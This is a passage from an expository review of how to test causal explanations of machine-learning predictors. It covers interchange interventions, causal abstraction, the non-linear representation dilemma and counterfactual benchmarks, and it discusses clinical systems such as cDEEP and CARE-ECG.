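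Chen and Zhao found little difference on ordinary test data between their model and five others, including the causally reliable bottleneck. The exception was adding two handwritten digits, where their model was the most accurate. The gains were large when the neural network could barely recognize the images. After they turned the images upside down, accuracy on the digits fell from over 92% to below 20%. With one digit corrected, their model beat the next best by 23 percentage points on the sum.

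This is a weaker test of causal reasoning than it sounds. With upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as $\alpha$ increased to 1, where the model updates the remaining attributes without using the image. Much of the gain therefore came from relying on general frequencies when the image was useless as evidence. The circuit also had the correct graph, because Chen and Zhao generated the digits from their own causal model. They assume throughout that the graph is known, that the attributes contain everything relevant to the outcome, and that no hidden variable affects several attributes.

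All three designs treat a correction as an intervention, which is questionable when a doctor is merely fixing a mistake. If a direct measurement shows that a patient's kidneys are worse than the model estimated, the patient hasn't changed, and the measurement is some evidence that inflammation, a cause of poor kidney function in the graph, is higher too. A graph-based model will update the effects of kidney function but leave inflammation alone, because intervening on a variable doesn't change its causes. That is correct for predicting what would happen if a treatment changed the kidneys, but when a doctor corrects an estimate, the model should revise its estimate of inflammation as well. De Felice and colleagues criticise models that update concepts by correlation, but such an update is appropriate in this case.

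*Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) fixes more of the computation in advance. It uses labelled concepts to align the encoder's outputs with the nodes of a graph, then finds the directions of the edges by intervening in the environment and observing the response. After that, it fits a local mechanism for each variable and freezes the encoder, graph and mechanisms before testing. A user who has understood a mechanism once can therefore apply that understanding to later cases. But the method requires an environment that allows these experiments, which a hospital usually doesn't.

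*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) leaves out arrows between concepts and focuses on whether the named concepts drive the output. The model represents each concept as a vector whose length shows how strongly the concept is present, so an absent concept contributes almost nothing. Optional training terms push the output to depend only on the concepts present and to equal the sum of their separate contributions.

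They compared this design, without the optional terms, with an ordinary concept bottleneck on the CUB bird photographs. For each picture they set every concept to "absent" in turn and recorded how much the output changed, which should be very little for concepts that were already absent. Concepts that were present accounted for 91.3% of the total change in their design and 41.6% in the ordinary bottleneck, although both recognised the concepts with at least 97% accuracy. The ordinary model's head was probably responding to small differences among scores that all indicated absence, the same fault as on the fever ward.

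The measure can't count reasoning from absence in a model's favour, such as when a doctor considers an infection less likely because the patient has no fever. It is still a useful check on designs that look transparent. In an aircraft control task, mislabelling 10% of the training concepts cut the share of the effect carried by the right concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy in recognising the concepts hardly changed.

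## How to test whether a graph describes a predictor's reasoning

When a designer builds a graph into a program, anyone who reads the code can check that the program follows it. A graph proposed for an already trained network needs a different kind of check. Suppose an analyst thinks that a hospital's network estimates inflammation, uses that estimate to work out kidney function, and combines the two into a risk score. This claim is easier to test than a causal claim about patients, because the analyst can record every number inside the network, change any of them, and rerun the network on the same patient. But some tests are much weaker than others, and researchers often overstate weak evidence.

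Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence with a ladder of causal questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. The lowest rung is association (do two things go together?), the next is intervention (does changing one change the other?), and the highest is the counterfactual (would changing it have altered the result in this particular case?). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Applied to the hospital's network, the scheme looks like this, with the first two rows both on the lowest rung:

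| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The graph predicts the network's scores | The two agree on patients like those tested | Whether the network computes its scores that way |
| A second program can read kidney function from the network's activity | The activity contains information about kidney function | Whether the network uses it |
| Overwriting that activity changes the scores | This change affects the scores of the tested patients, on average | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works the same way for other patients |
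| Overwriting it would have changed this patient's score | This change would have altered this prediction | What would happen to anyone else |

Interventions are stronger evidence than associations, but analysts can easily conclude too much from them. Suppose the network stores two copies of its kidney damage estimate, both equal to 3, and uses whichever is larger. Overwriting the first copy with 6 raises the risk score, but overwriting it with 0 changes nothing, because the second copy is still 3. Raising the first copy is sufficient to change the score, but the copy isn't necessary for producing it. An analyst who tried only the first overwrite might call that copy the network's kidney mechanism and miss the second one.

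In a pilot study of how researchers word their findings, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims about the insides of models from 50 papers. They compared what each claim seemed to assert with what the procedure behind it could establish. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Joshi and colleagues call these gaps potential because the figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they had to place on the ladder themselves.

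### Matching outputs

A graph can match a network's outputs perfectly for reasons that have nothing to do with how the network works. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, build a causal graph for one input at a time. Each node in the middle of the graph stands for a set $S$ of input variables, and it adds a weight $w_S$ to the output when none of those variables is masked:

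$$w_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

Here $v(x_{S'})$ is the network's output when only the variables in $S'$ are unmasked. Ren and colleagues prove that the graph then gives the same output as the network on all $2^n$ masked versions of an input with $n$ variables.

A network that takes two blood results as inputs might output 1 when both are masked, 3 when it sees only creatinine, 2 when it sees only C-reactive protein, and 7 when it sees both. The graph's weights would then be 1 for the empty set, 2 for creatinine, 1 for C-reactive protein, and $7 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 3$ for the pair. These add up to 7, and they reproduce the other three outputs too. But four weights can reproduce any four outputs, so an untrained network would also have a perfectly matching graph.

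The match guarantees only that the graph and the network give the same outputs, though Ren and colleagues write that it guarantees the same logic. In their experiments, between 10 and 100 of these sets were enough to approximate most networks well. This finding is more informative than the match because it could have turned out otherwise. They also make clear that their graphs describe how a network's output relates to its input, not causes in the world.

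Surrogate graphs for game-playing agents rest on the same kind of evidence. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explain agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They record a trained agent's play and reduce each moment to a few quantities that people understand, such as the number of soldiers of each type on each side. They then draw an arrow from one quantity to another if a statistical model indicates with high confidence that the first affects how the second changes.

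One test of the graphs was to predict the agent's next action in four games. Predictions that used the graph were right 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 80% to 94% for a decision tree that used no graph. The graph method did better in three games and worse in the simplest one. In a study with eight experienced players, those who could see the graph correctly answered all eight questions about what would happen next, while those who saw standard feature scores and the earlier moves got four out of eight.

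The paper claims no more than this evidence supports. It presents the graphs as "behaviorally faithful to the policy over collected trajectories" and says they are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning. Some arrows may not be specific to the agent. For example, more barracks lead to more soldiers partly because of the game's rules, which apply to every player.

### Decoding a variable

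An analyst can train a probe, a small program that predicts a variable from the network's internal activity. In the hospital's case, a successful probe for inflammation would be unsurprising because C-reactive protein is one of the network's inputs. The probe could work on any layer that still contains most of the blood panel.

Probes can even succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe could still predict, to some extent, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, because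 information in the sentences was preserved as they passed through the random network.

### Swapping values between two patients

The theory of causal abstraction sets a stricter standard. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a complicated one. For each variable in the graph, the analyst picks a group of the network's internal numbers, with no overlap between groups, and a rule $\tau$ that translates those numbers into a value of the variable. The analyst may ignore any numbers left over. The graph is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ on the network that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the graph,

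$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{graph after } \omega(i)$$

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the graph.

The analyst also has to choose which values to put in. Arbitrary values might push the network into a state that no patient's data would produce. An interchange intervention reduces this risk by taking the new value from a run on another real input.

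Suppose the proposed graph has three nodes (inflammation, kidney function and risk) and the same equations as before. Kidney function is $-0.5$ times inflammation plus a remainder $u$, and the score is inflammation minus twice kidney function. The hospital flags a patient as high-risk if the score exceeds 2.5.

- Patient A has inflammation of 2 and $u = -0.5$, so kidney function is −1.5 and the score is 5 (high).
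- Patient B has inflammation of 0 and $u = -1$, so kidney function is −1 and the score is 2 (low).

The test then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on patient B and record the numbers that are supposed to hold inflammation.
2. Run it on patient A, but overwrite those numbers with the ones from B. Let the rest of the computation continue.
3. Make the same change in the graph. With A's inflammation set to 0, kidney function becomes −0.5 and the score becomes 1, which is low.
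4. Compare the two results.

A network that follows the graph will also give 1. The hospital's original predictor estimated both latent variables at once from the blood panel, so its kidney estimate stays at −1.5 and it gives 3, which is high. Here are all four possible swaps between these patients:

| Swap | Graph | Predictor that estimates both at once | Same flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets B's inflammation | 1 (low) | 3 (high) | No |
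| B gets A's inflammation | 6 (high) | 4 (high) | Yes |
| A gets B's kidney function | 4 (high) | 4 (high) | Yes |
| B gets A's kidney function | 3 (high) | 3 (high) | Yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the graph's:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with matching outputs}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

The predictor scores 75% here, although it lacks the arrow from inflammation to kidney function. Comparing the scores instead of the flags would have revealed a second mismatch. More kidney swaps could not have revealed the missing arrow, because the versions with and without the arrow respond to them identically. To test an arrow, an analyst has to swap the variable at its tail, which in this case is inflammation.

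The analyst should also compare the accuracy with that of an untrained network on the same test. Suppose the trained network matches the graph in 820 out of 1,000 swaps and the untrained one in 800. The trained network has closed only a tenth of the gap between 800 and a perfect score. Even that may be luck, since the difference is 2 percentage points and its margin of error is about 3.4 points if the swaps are independent, and wider if they reuse the same patients. An untrained network could score this high if most swaps should leave the flag unchanged, or if the analyst used a learned procedure to decide which numbers to swap and the matches came from that procedure rather than the network.

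### Finding a variable inside a network

A causal latent variable model has a column for each latent variable, so the analyst knows what to overwrite. An ordinary network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that stores two yes-or-no values in two neurons, with the axes rotated by 20 degrees. Each neuron holds a mixture of both values, so swapping one neuron's activation partly changes both. After rotating the coordinates back, the analyst can swap either value on its own.

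In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance. A method called distributed alignment search learns it, in the form of an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates. The analyst reserves a block of the new coordinates for inflammation, then repeats these steps for many pairs of patients:

1. Run both patients as far as the chosen layer, which gives activity $h_A$ and $h_B$.
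2. Convert both into the new coordinates, $\phi(h_A)$ and $\phi(h_B)$.
3. Replace the inflammation block in A's coordinates with B's.
4. Convert back with $\phi^{-1}$ and run the rest of the network.
5. Adjust $\phi$ to bring the output closer to the graph's answer, leaving the network's own weights alone.

If the accuracy is high on new pairs, the analyst concludes that the block holds inflammation.

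Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a puzzle with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They wrote a network by hand to follow this algorithm and confirmed that it agreed with the graph after each of the more than half a million permitted swaps. In a network that learned the puzzle from examples, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights, but they found coordinates that fitted it by learning a rotation.

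### When the map does the work

Step 5 is the weak point of this method, because it trains the map on the graph's answers. A flexible enough map could learn to produce those answers itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, analysts can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. The theorem has five assumptions:

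- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps all inputs distinct, so no information is lost on the way.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the proof requires only that each input produce a distinct state in each layer and that the network be able to produce every output. A map of unlimited complexity can then identify the two inputs from their states, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and put the layer into a state that leads to that output.

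Their experiments show that this can happen with maps of ordinary size. On the shapes puzzle, rotations had fitted the algorithm much better in the early layers of a trained network than in the last one, which seemed to show where the network did its comparisons. With a non-linear map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons happened. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

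Sutter and colleagues also tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, on a language task. For example, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply the missing name, "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names, then uses the order to choose one. Only the two larger sizes ever learn the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights, and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after full training. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but evidently a map can align the algorithm with a network that can't.

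The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting the map to rotations keeps the test from being trivial, but assumes that networks store information in straight directions, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored this way. More complex maps avoid this assumption, but high accuracy may then reflect the map rather than the network.

Sutter and colleagues' data give some support for the restriction to rotations. As the largest model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. They find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the restriction. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

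Testing on new cases helps if they differ from the training cases in ways that would reveal memorisation. The non-linear maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names had not appeared in training. In a hospital, new patients from the same wards might be too similar to the old ones to show that a map has memorised patterns. Patients from another hospital, or with unfamiliar combinations of results, would be a better test.

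The dilemma is less serious for a causal latent variable model with one column per variable. The claim that column 1 holds inflammation already fixes the map, so the analyst has no map to learn and no flexibility to exploit. The dilemma applies in full when an analyst looks for a latent graph inside an ordinary network.

### Many explanations of one network

Even with a fixed set of rules, several graphs can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for the first without the second and the second without the first.

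In one network, researchers found 85 sub-networks that gave the right answer on their own. For each one, they listed the labelings of its neurons as logical steps that matched its activity, and found about 536 on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 placements of steps onto neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

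As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

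These totals exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to know which graph the network follows. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a doctor has no reason to care which neurons hold the kidney estimate. The networks were also tiny. But two different algorithms passed perfectly in one network, so a perfect score for one graph does not rule out another. More data would not settle this, because Méloux and colleagues could already see every weight, though it sometimes can when several sets of latent variables fit the same patients. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

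Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that incompatible explanations can have equally good support. If an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it, several can be acceptable. That seems reasonable for an engineer who wants to know what a change will do, but it is less satisfactory for a rejected borrower who has asked for the reason. The lender could still report whatever all the graphs that survive testing agree on. For example, if they all have an arrow from income to creditworthiness, the lender could safely include that arrow in the explanation even when the rest of the graph is in doubt.

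### Statistical controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, state its uncertainty, and compare it against explicit alternatives. Papers usually report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, although it comes from a finite sample of swaps and often from a search that depends on a random start.

The easiest alternatives to produce are altered versions of the network. A copy with random weights shows how much of the result comes from the architecture and the method. A copy with one block of layers reset shows whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained copy shows whether the supposed mechanism appears along with the ability it is meant to explain. Shuffling the labels or randomly rotating a layer's activity requires no retraining of the network.

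Twenty such copies are enough for a basic significance test. If the trained network beats all 20, the $p$-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048. If three of the untrained copies do at least as well as the trained network's 820 matches, it is $4/21$, or about 0.19, which is not significant. The paper calls beating random networks a low bar. A trained network could easily pass this test while following a different graph that gives similar answers.

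Networks with a known mechanism allow a stricter test. An analyst can apply the whole method to a hand-written network, like the one for the shapes puzzle, and see whether it finds the right graph. Building a network that follows a rival graph and checking whether the method rejects the wrong one is just as useful. In the hospital example, that network would be a predictor that estimates inflammation and kidney function separately. Such a predictor can do deceptively well, as the 75% in the table shows.

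The paper also distinguishes two reasons why many explanations might fit. The analyst may have allowed too many kinds of explanation, in which case the remedy is to allow fewer. Or the network may have several redundant routes to the same answer, like the two copies of the kidney estimate. Restricting the explanations would then only hide some of the routes, so the analyst needs more targeted interventions, such as overwriting both copies together.

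### Predicting single counterfactuals

The top rung of the causal ladder concerns counterfactuals about individual cases. An analyst can test a counterfactual about a number inside a deterministic program by overwriting that number, rerunning the program for the same patient, and seeing what changes. A counterfactual about a concept is harder to test. To learn how the score would have differed if this patient had had less inflammation, the analyst needs the blood panel that the patient would then have had. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data, because somebody has to specify what stays fixed and what changes along with the concept.

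Benchmarks with simulated data can supply the missing panel or, in *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the missing text. Toker, Calderon and colleagues wrote a structural causal model for each of three tasks: detecting a disease from a patient's forum post, rating job applicants from a personal statement, and predicting violence against nurses from an interview. The language model GPT-4o turns each set of values into text, using a template and a few invented personal details. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute the variables that depend on it with all the noise terms fixed, and have GPT-4o generate a new text from the same template and details.

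They then run the classifier on both texts. The difference between its two predictions is an individual version of the causal concept effect, and it is what an explanation should have predicted. They use two scores. The error distance measures how far the predicted effects are from the real ones, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly ranks two changes by the size of their effect on a class's probability. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

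| Explanation method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a similar real text, judged by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match by predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match by exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by a general measure of text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Ask a language model to write the counterfactual | 0.55 | 0.49 |
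| Erase the concept from the classifier's activity (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods find a similar text in which the concept has the new value and compare the classifier's predictions for the two texts. Even the best method put about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order. Some of these mistakes would matter a lot. When GPT-4o rated job applicants, race was among the three concepts with the largest effect on its ratings, but the best method put age in the top three instead.

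The ranking of methods depends on where the counterfactuals come from. In an older benchmark, where people edited restaurant reviews by hand, counterfactuals from language models did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating such edits, which is a different skill from predicting how a change would spread through a causal model. GPT-4o wrote the texts for their own study and was also one of its five classifiers. They also say that their causal models are not meant to mirror the real world.

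A predictor can depart from the causal structure behind its data, as GPT-4o did in the benchmark. In the simulated interviews, changing a nurse's age shifted the true probabilities of violence by a total of 1.15 on average, but shifted GPT-4o's predictions by only 0.30. An explanation based on the true causal model would therefore greatly overstate the effect of age on GPT-4o's predictions.

A good score on this test would not show how a classifier reaches its answer. The reference effects measure only how the final prediction changes when a concept changes, along with everything else in the text that changes with it. Two classifiers with the same predictions would have the same reference effects, even if they reached those predictions differently. Counterfactual texts can test whether the named concepts affect the output as stated, and internal swaps can be used alongside them to test the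 steps in between.

### A protocol for a latent-graph explanation

A hospital that wants to rely on the explanation "the risk is high because inflammation is high and has damaged the kidneys" could reasonably test it as follows.

1. **Fix the claim first.** Write down the graph, the rule for each arrow, and which column or group of neurons holds each variable. If a learned map locates the variables, state what kind of map it is. Set aside some patients for the final test, including some from another hospital.
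2. **Swap the variable at the tail of each arrow.** After swapping inflammation between patients, record the kidney estimate as well as the risk score. Where the graph has no path between two variables, check that swapping one leaves the other alone.
3. **Swap everything else.** Hold all the named variables at patient A's values and take the rest of the network's activity from patient B. The score should stay the same. This exposes residual channels and weights that change with the input, though not extra information inside a named column, which needs the leakage tests with true labels.
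4. **Score the informative swaps separately.** Compare risk scores, not just flags, and report the accuracy on swaps that should change the answer apart from the accuracy on those that should not.
5. **Run the controls.** Repeat the whole procedure, including the training of any map, on at least 20 copies with random weights, on a network known to follow the graph, and on one known to follow a rival graph. Give the uncertainty of every result.
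6. **Say in advance what would refute the explanation.** If swapping inflammation leaves the kidney estimate unchanged, the arrow does not describe the predictor. If the score moves in step 3, the explanation has left out something that the prediction depends on. If the accuracy on new patients falls within the range of the random copies, the test has found no evidence for the graph, and if a rival graph does equally well, the hospital should report only what the two have in common.

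A predictor with the graph built into its code will pass step 2 automatically, and so will an untrained copy, because the graph describes how values move through both. These models are most likely to fail at step 3. In the example of the two patients with equal kidney damage whose samples went to different laboratories, the predictor would have passed every swap along the graph but failed when everything else was swapped.

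## What studies in healthcare and finance have shown

Researchers who build causal predictors for hospitals and banks have seldom tested whether the explanations are faithful. They usually report the predictor's accuracy and whether its explanations agree with what doctors or bankers already believe. Neither result shows how the predictor reached its answers, but the system's design often does.

Many of these systems have no latent variables. Their graphs connect measured quantities, such as blood test results or a company's sales, so there is little doubt about what the variables' names mean (premise 2). It still matters whether the graph is accurate, whether the prediction depends only on the named variables, and whether the predictor follows the graph's arrows when computing its answer.

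### Warning systems in intensive care

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, describe cDEEP, an early-warning system. Every two hours it estimates a patient's risk of six outcomes over the next day: kidney injury, acute respiratory distress syndrome (a form of lung failure), circulatory failure, delirium, sepsis and death. The researchers trained and tested it on records of 187,427 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU, two large American databases. Its 39 inputs include blood tests, blood pressure and age.

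Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the graph fixed, and train a neural network to predict each outcome from the variables that have an arrow to it.
2. Hold the network fixed, and adjust the probability of each arrow. A penalty on the total removes arrows that do little for the prediction.

Between 17 and 27 variables survived for each outcome.

cDEEP reached an AUROC of 0.915 for kidney injury and 0.906 for death. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher risk score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC for death makes the system look better than it is, because death followed within a day after only 0.9% of predictions. Precision for death, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged only about 0.194 across alarm thresholds. This is roughly 20 times better than random alarms, but about four in five alarms would be false.

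Cheng and colleagues use a definition of cause that makes these arrows true of the predictor. Variable $i$ causes the outcome if some change in its value changes the network's output:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_N) \neq f(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_N)$$

An arrow from creatinine to kidney injury therefore means that the network uses creatinine to predict the injury. It is doubtful that creatinine causes the injury, because creatinine rises when the kidneys are already filtering badly. Cheng and colleagues call it a diagnostic marker, and they explain the fast heart rate and breathing behind the lung-failure prediction as the body's response to low oxygen. Their graph could not have shown any of these inputs as effects, because they assumed that outcomes never cause inputs. The assumption fits the timing, since the outcome comes later, but an input can be an early sign of a disease without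 being a cause of it.

cDEEP also has a second graph, of arrows between the measured variables, which Cheng and colleagues fitted separately by predicting each variable's next value. Joining the two graphs gives paths such as chloride → blood urea nitrogen → circulatory failure, and they present this path as the reasoning behind the prediction. But the network that predicts circulatory failure takes in all its inputs at once and does not use the second graph. If chloride is one of those inputs, it affects the score without passing through urea. If it isn't, changing it leaves the score alone. Premise 4 fails for these paths either way.

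For individual patients, the system changes one variable, keeps the others fixed and reports how much the score moves. This is the right calculation for an audit. However, Cheng and colleagues also suggest that doctors follow a path backwards to find something they can treat, which requires the path to show what causes what in patients. They support the paths by pointing to agreement with the medical literature. Their data come from patients under treatment, and they leave modelling those treatments to a later version. For example, doctors raise the pressure on a ventilator when a patient's lungs are failing, so high pressure could predict kidney injury because it reduces blood flow to the kidneys, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, or because the sickest patients receive it.

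cDEEP handles missing values by adding an indicator for each variable that records whether its value is missing, rather than by filling them in. Doctors often order a lactate test because they are worried about a patient, so "lactate" in an explanation could partly reflect the decision to measure it.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar patients by training it on people aged 75 or under and then applying it to older ones. Using only the selected variables, it usually matched or beat methods designed to handle such differences between training and test data. A version that used all the variables did even better. A hospital that wanted the most accurate version would therefore lose the shorter list of inputs, which is a large part of why the system is easy to explain.

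A graph can have even less influence when a language model makes the prediction. *No Black Boxes* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes II-KEA, which predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next admission from earlier ones. One language-model agent summarises Wikipedia pages about the diseases. Another draws a causal graph of the diseases and revises it based on how well it fits hospital records. A third makes the prediction and explains it. The system beat a strong earlier model by 2.44% on MIMIC-IV, on a score that balances missed diagnoses against false ones.

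Han and colleagues call the system "inherently interpretable". But the deciding agent also receives the patient's history, a list of candidate diseases and the summaries, so it could reach its answer without the graph. The researchers removed the causal agent in one experiment, which can show whether the graph affects accuracy. They would need to delete a particular arrow and rerun the deciding agent to find out whether a particular diagnosis depends on that arrow.

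### Latent factors in heart traces

*CARE-ECG* describes a system much closer to the hospital model with inflammation and kidney function. It gets from a ten-second heart trace to a written answer in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the trace into a set of latent numbers. It learns to do this alongside a decoder that rebuilds the trace from them.
2. The program sorts each latent variable into bins with equal numbers of cases, such as low, medium and high.
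3. A Bayesian network, which is a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents, computes the probability of each diagnosis from the bins.
4. A language model writes the answer, using the most influential latent variables and retrieved medical documents.

Binning the variables avoids the rescaling problem once someone has chosen each variable's direction, but the network can't distinguish between patients in the same bin.

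The way the encoder learns is harder to justify. Training pulls the latent variables towards a distribution in which they are all independent:

$$p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$$

Independent columns are a poor match for factors that cause one another. For example, the QT interval (roughly the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover) shortens as the heart beats faster. Two independent columns could represent heart rate and whatever is left of the QT interval after allowing for heart rate, but not heart rate and the QT interval itself. Cardiologists use a corrected QT interval of this kind, so the second column might be useful, but anyone who took it for the QT interval itself would misread it.

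The independent distribution also conflicts with step 3. If training made the latent variables fully independent, there would be no dependence among them for arrows to explain. Any arrows between them must come from the clinical knowledge the designers used to start the graph, or from dependence training failed to remove. Arrows between the latent variables and the diagnoses do not have this problem. Independence also does not identify the variables, as the old rotation argument shows.

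With GPT-4 as the language model, the system was 84% accurate on a set of expert-checked questions about heart traces and 76% accurate on PTB-XL, a collection of about 22,000 traces with diagnoses. The best rival system scored 76% and 70%. These figures measure the accuracy of the written answers, not of the Bayesian network alone.

The main score for causal explanation measures whether the text mentions the network's most influential factors. The system scored 0.96 on the expert questions, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. But the prompt lists those factors for the language model, so a high score mostly shows that the language model repeats them. If the draft agrees too little with the retrieved documents, a safety check removes the factors from the prompt, and the language model writes a new explanation from the documents alone. The new text may be medically sounder, but it is no longer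 a faithful explanation of how the network reached the diagnosis.

The system also answers questions such as whether the risk of a heart attack would fall if the QT interval were shorter. It looks for the smallest change in bins that would alter the most likely diagnosis, then recalculates as if it had observed the new bins. The result correctly describes how the network responds to different evidence, but predicting the effect of a drug that shortens the interval would require modelling an intervention instead.

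None of the reported scores compares a latent variable with the measurement it supposedly represents. This comparison would be easy for the QT interval, because a cardiologist can measure it on the same ECG trace.

Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, propose a useful test of premise 3, although they offer a framework rather than a trained system. In their model of lung cancer risk, a latent disease state affects both the CT scan and the patient's outcome, while the scanner's settings affect only the scan. A prediction based on the disease should therefore change with the disease and stay the same when the settings change. A hospital could check whether the settings affect the prediction by processing one patient's scan with different settings and comparing the scores.

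Das and Tan reason that because scanner settings do not alter the disease, changes in them "do not affect the predicted outcome". That follows for the patient's outcome, but the hospital would still need to test whether changing the settings affects the predictor's output.

### Causes and effects of heart failure

*Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* compares the features that matter to a predictor with the causes and effects of the disease. The researchers used 33 clinical variables from 7,333 men in an American research programme, 4,799 of whom had heart failure. Because their causal discovery methods could not handle a yes-or-no diagnosis, they trained a neural network until it was 90% accurate, dropped the patients it misclassified, and used its risk score in place of the diagnosis.

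The score is a prediction, so the 33 variables can be causes of it but not effects. Yet one of the resulting graphs lists 11 variables as effects of heart failure. They may well be effects of the disease, but the method was analysing the score.

The researchers conclude that features correlated with heart failure are "rarely found as effect variables". Their own results don't support this. Here are the five variables most strongly correlated with the score, with their roles according to the two causal discovery methods:

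| Variable | Correlation with the score | Nonlinear method | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.55 | Cause | Effect |
| Haemoglobin | −0.44 | Effect | Effect |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.43 | Effect | Effect |
| Haematocrit (share of blood made up of red cells) | −0.40 | Effect | Effect |
| Variation in red-cell size | 0.39 | Cause | Effect |

The nonlinear method identifies three of the five features as effects, and the linear method identifies all five as effects. The researchers based their conclusion on a different comparison. With the nonlinear method, ranking the causes by correlation gave nearly the same order as ranking them by causal strength (a rank correlation of 0.82), while the match was weaker for the effects (0.65). This comparison does not show how often a strongly correlated feature is an effect.

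The two methods also give opposite causal directions for 9 of the 22 variables that appear in both graphs. The linear method's graph shows heart failure causing age, which the researchers reasonably count against that method. Common sense can settle the direction for a variable like age, but a doctor would need other evidence for glucose or platelet count, where the methods also differ.

Their most useful result concerns a separate predictor made of decision trees, whose feature importance scores matched the nonlinear method's causal strengths almost equally well for causes (0.89) and for effects (0.90). An important feature could therefore be a cause or an effect, and a doctor could not tell from its importance whether treating it would help.

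### What a doctor needs from an explanation

Doctors did not rate the explanations in the evaluations of cDEEP or CARE-ECG, or in the heart-failure study. CARE-ECG's explanations were scored automatically, although experts had validated questions in one of its benchmarks. II-KEA lets clinicians add comments, but Han and colleagues left these blank when they measured its accuracy. An exception is Bahadori and colleagues' 2017 study, in which a clinical expert reviewed the explanations blind but could judge only their plausibility.

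A useful evaluation would depend on the decision the doctor has to make. If a system warns of kidney injury because a patient's creatinine is high, the doctor first has to decide whether to believe the warning, since the patient may be unusually muscular or the laboratory may have made a mistake. The doctor needs a faithful explanation to decide this, including what the score would have been with a normal creatinine reading. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some records and counting how often doctors catch them with and without the explanation.

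If the warning is believable, the doctor must then choose a treatment, which requires evidence about patients, either from trials or from a causal model that someone has tested against patient data. A path drawn from one blood result to another and then to the outcome seems to support both the warning and the choice of treatment, so a system that shows such paths should indicate which of the two it has evidence for.

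### How far data can narrow down a market's structure

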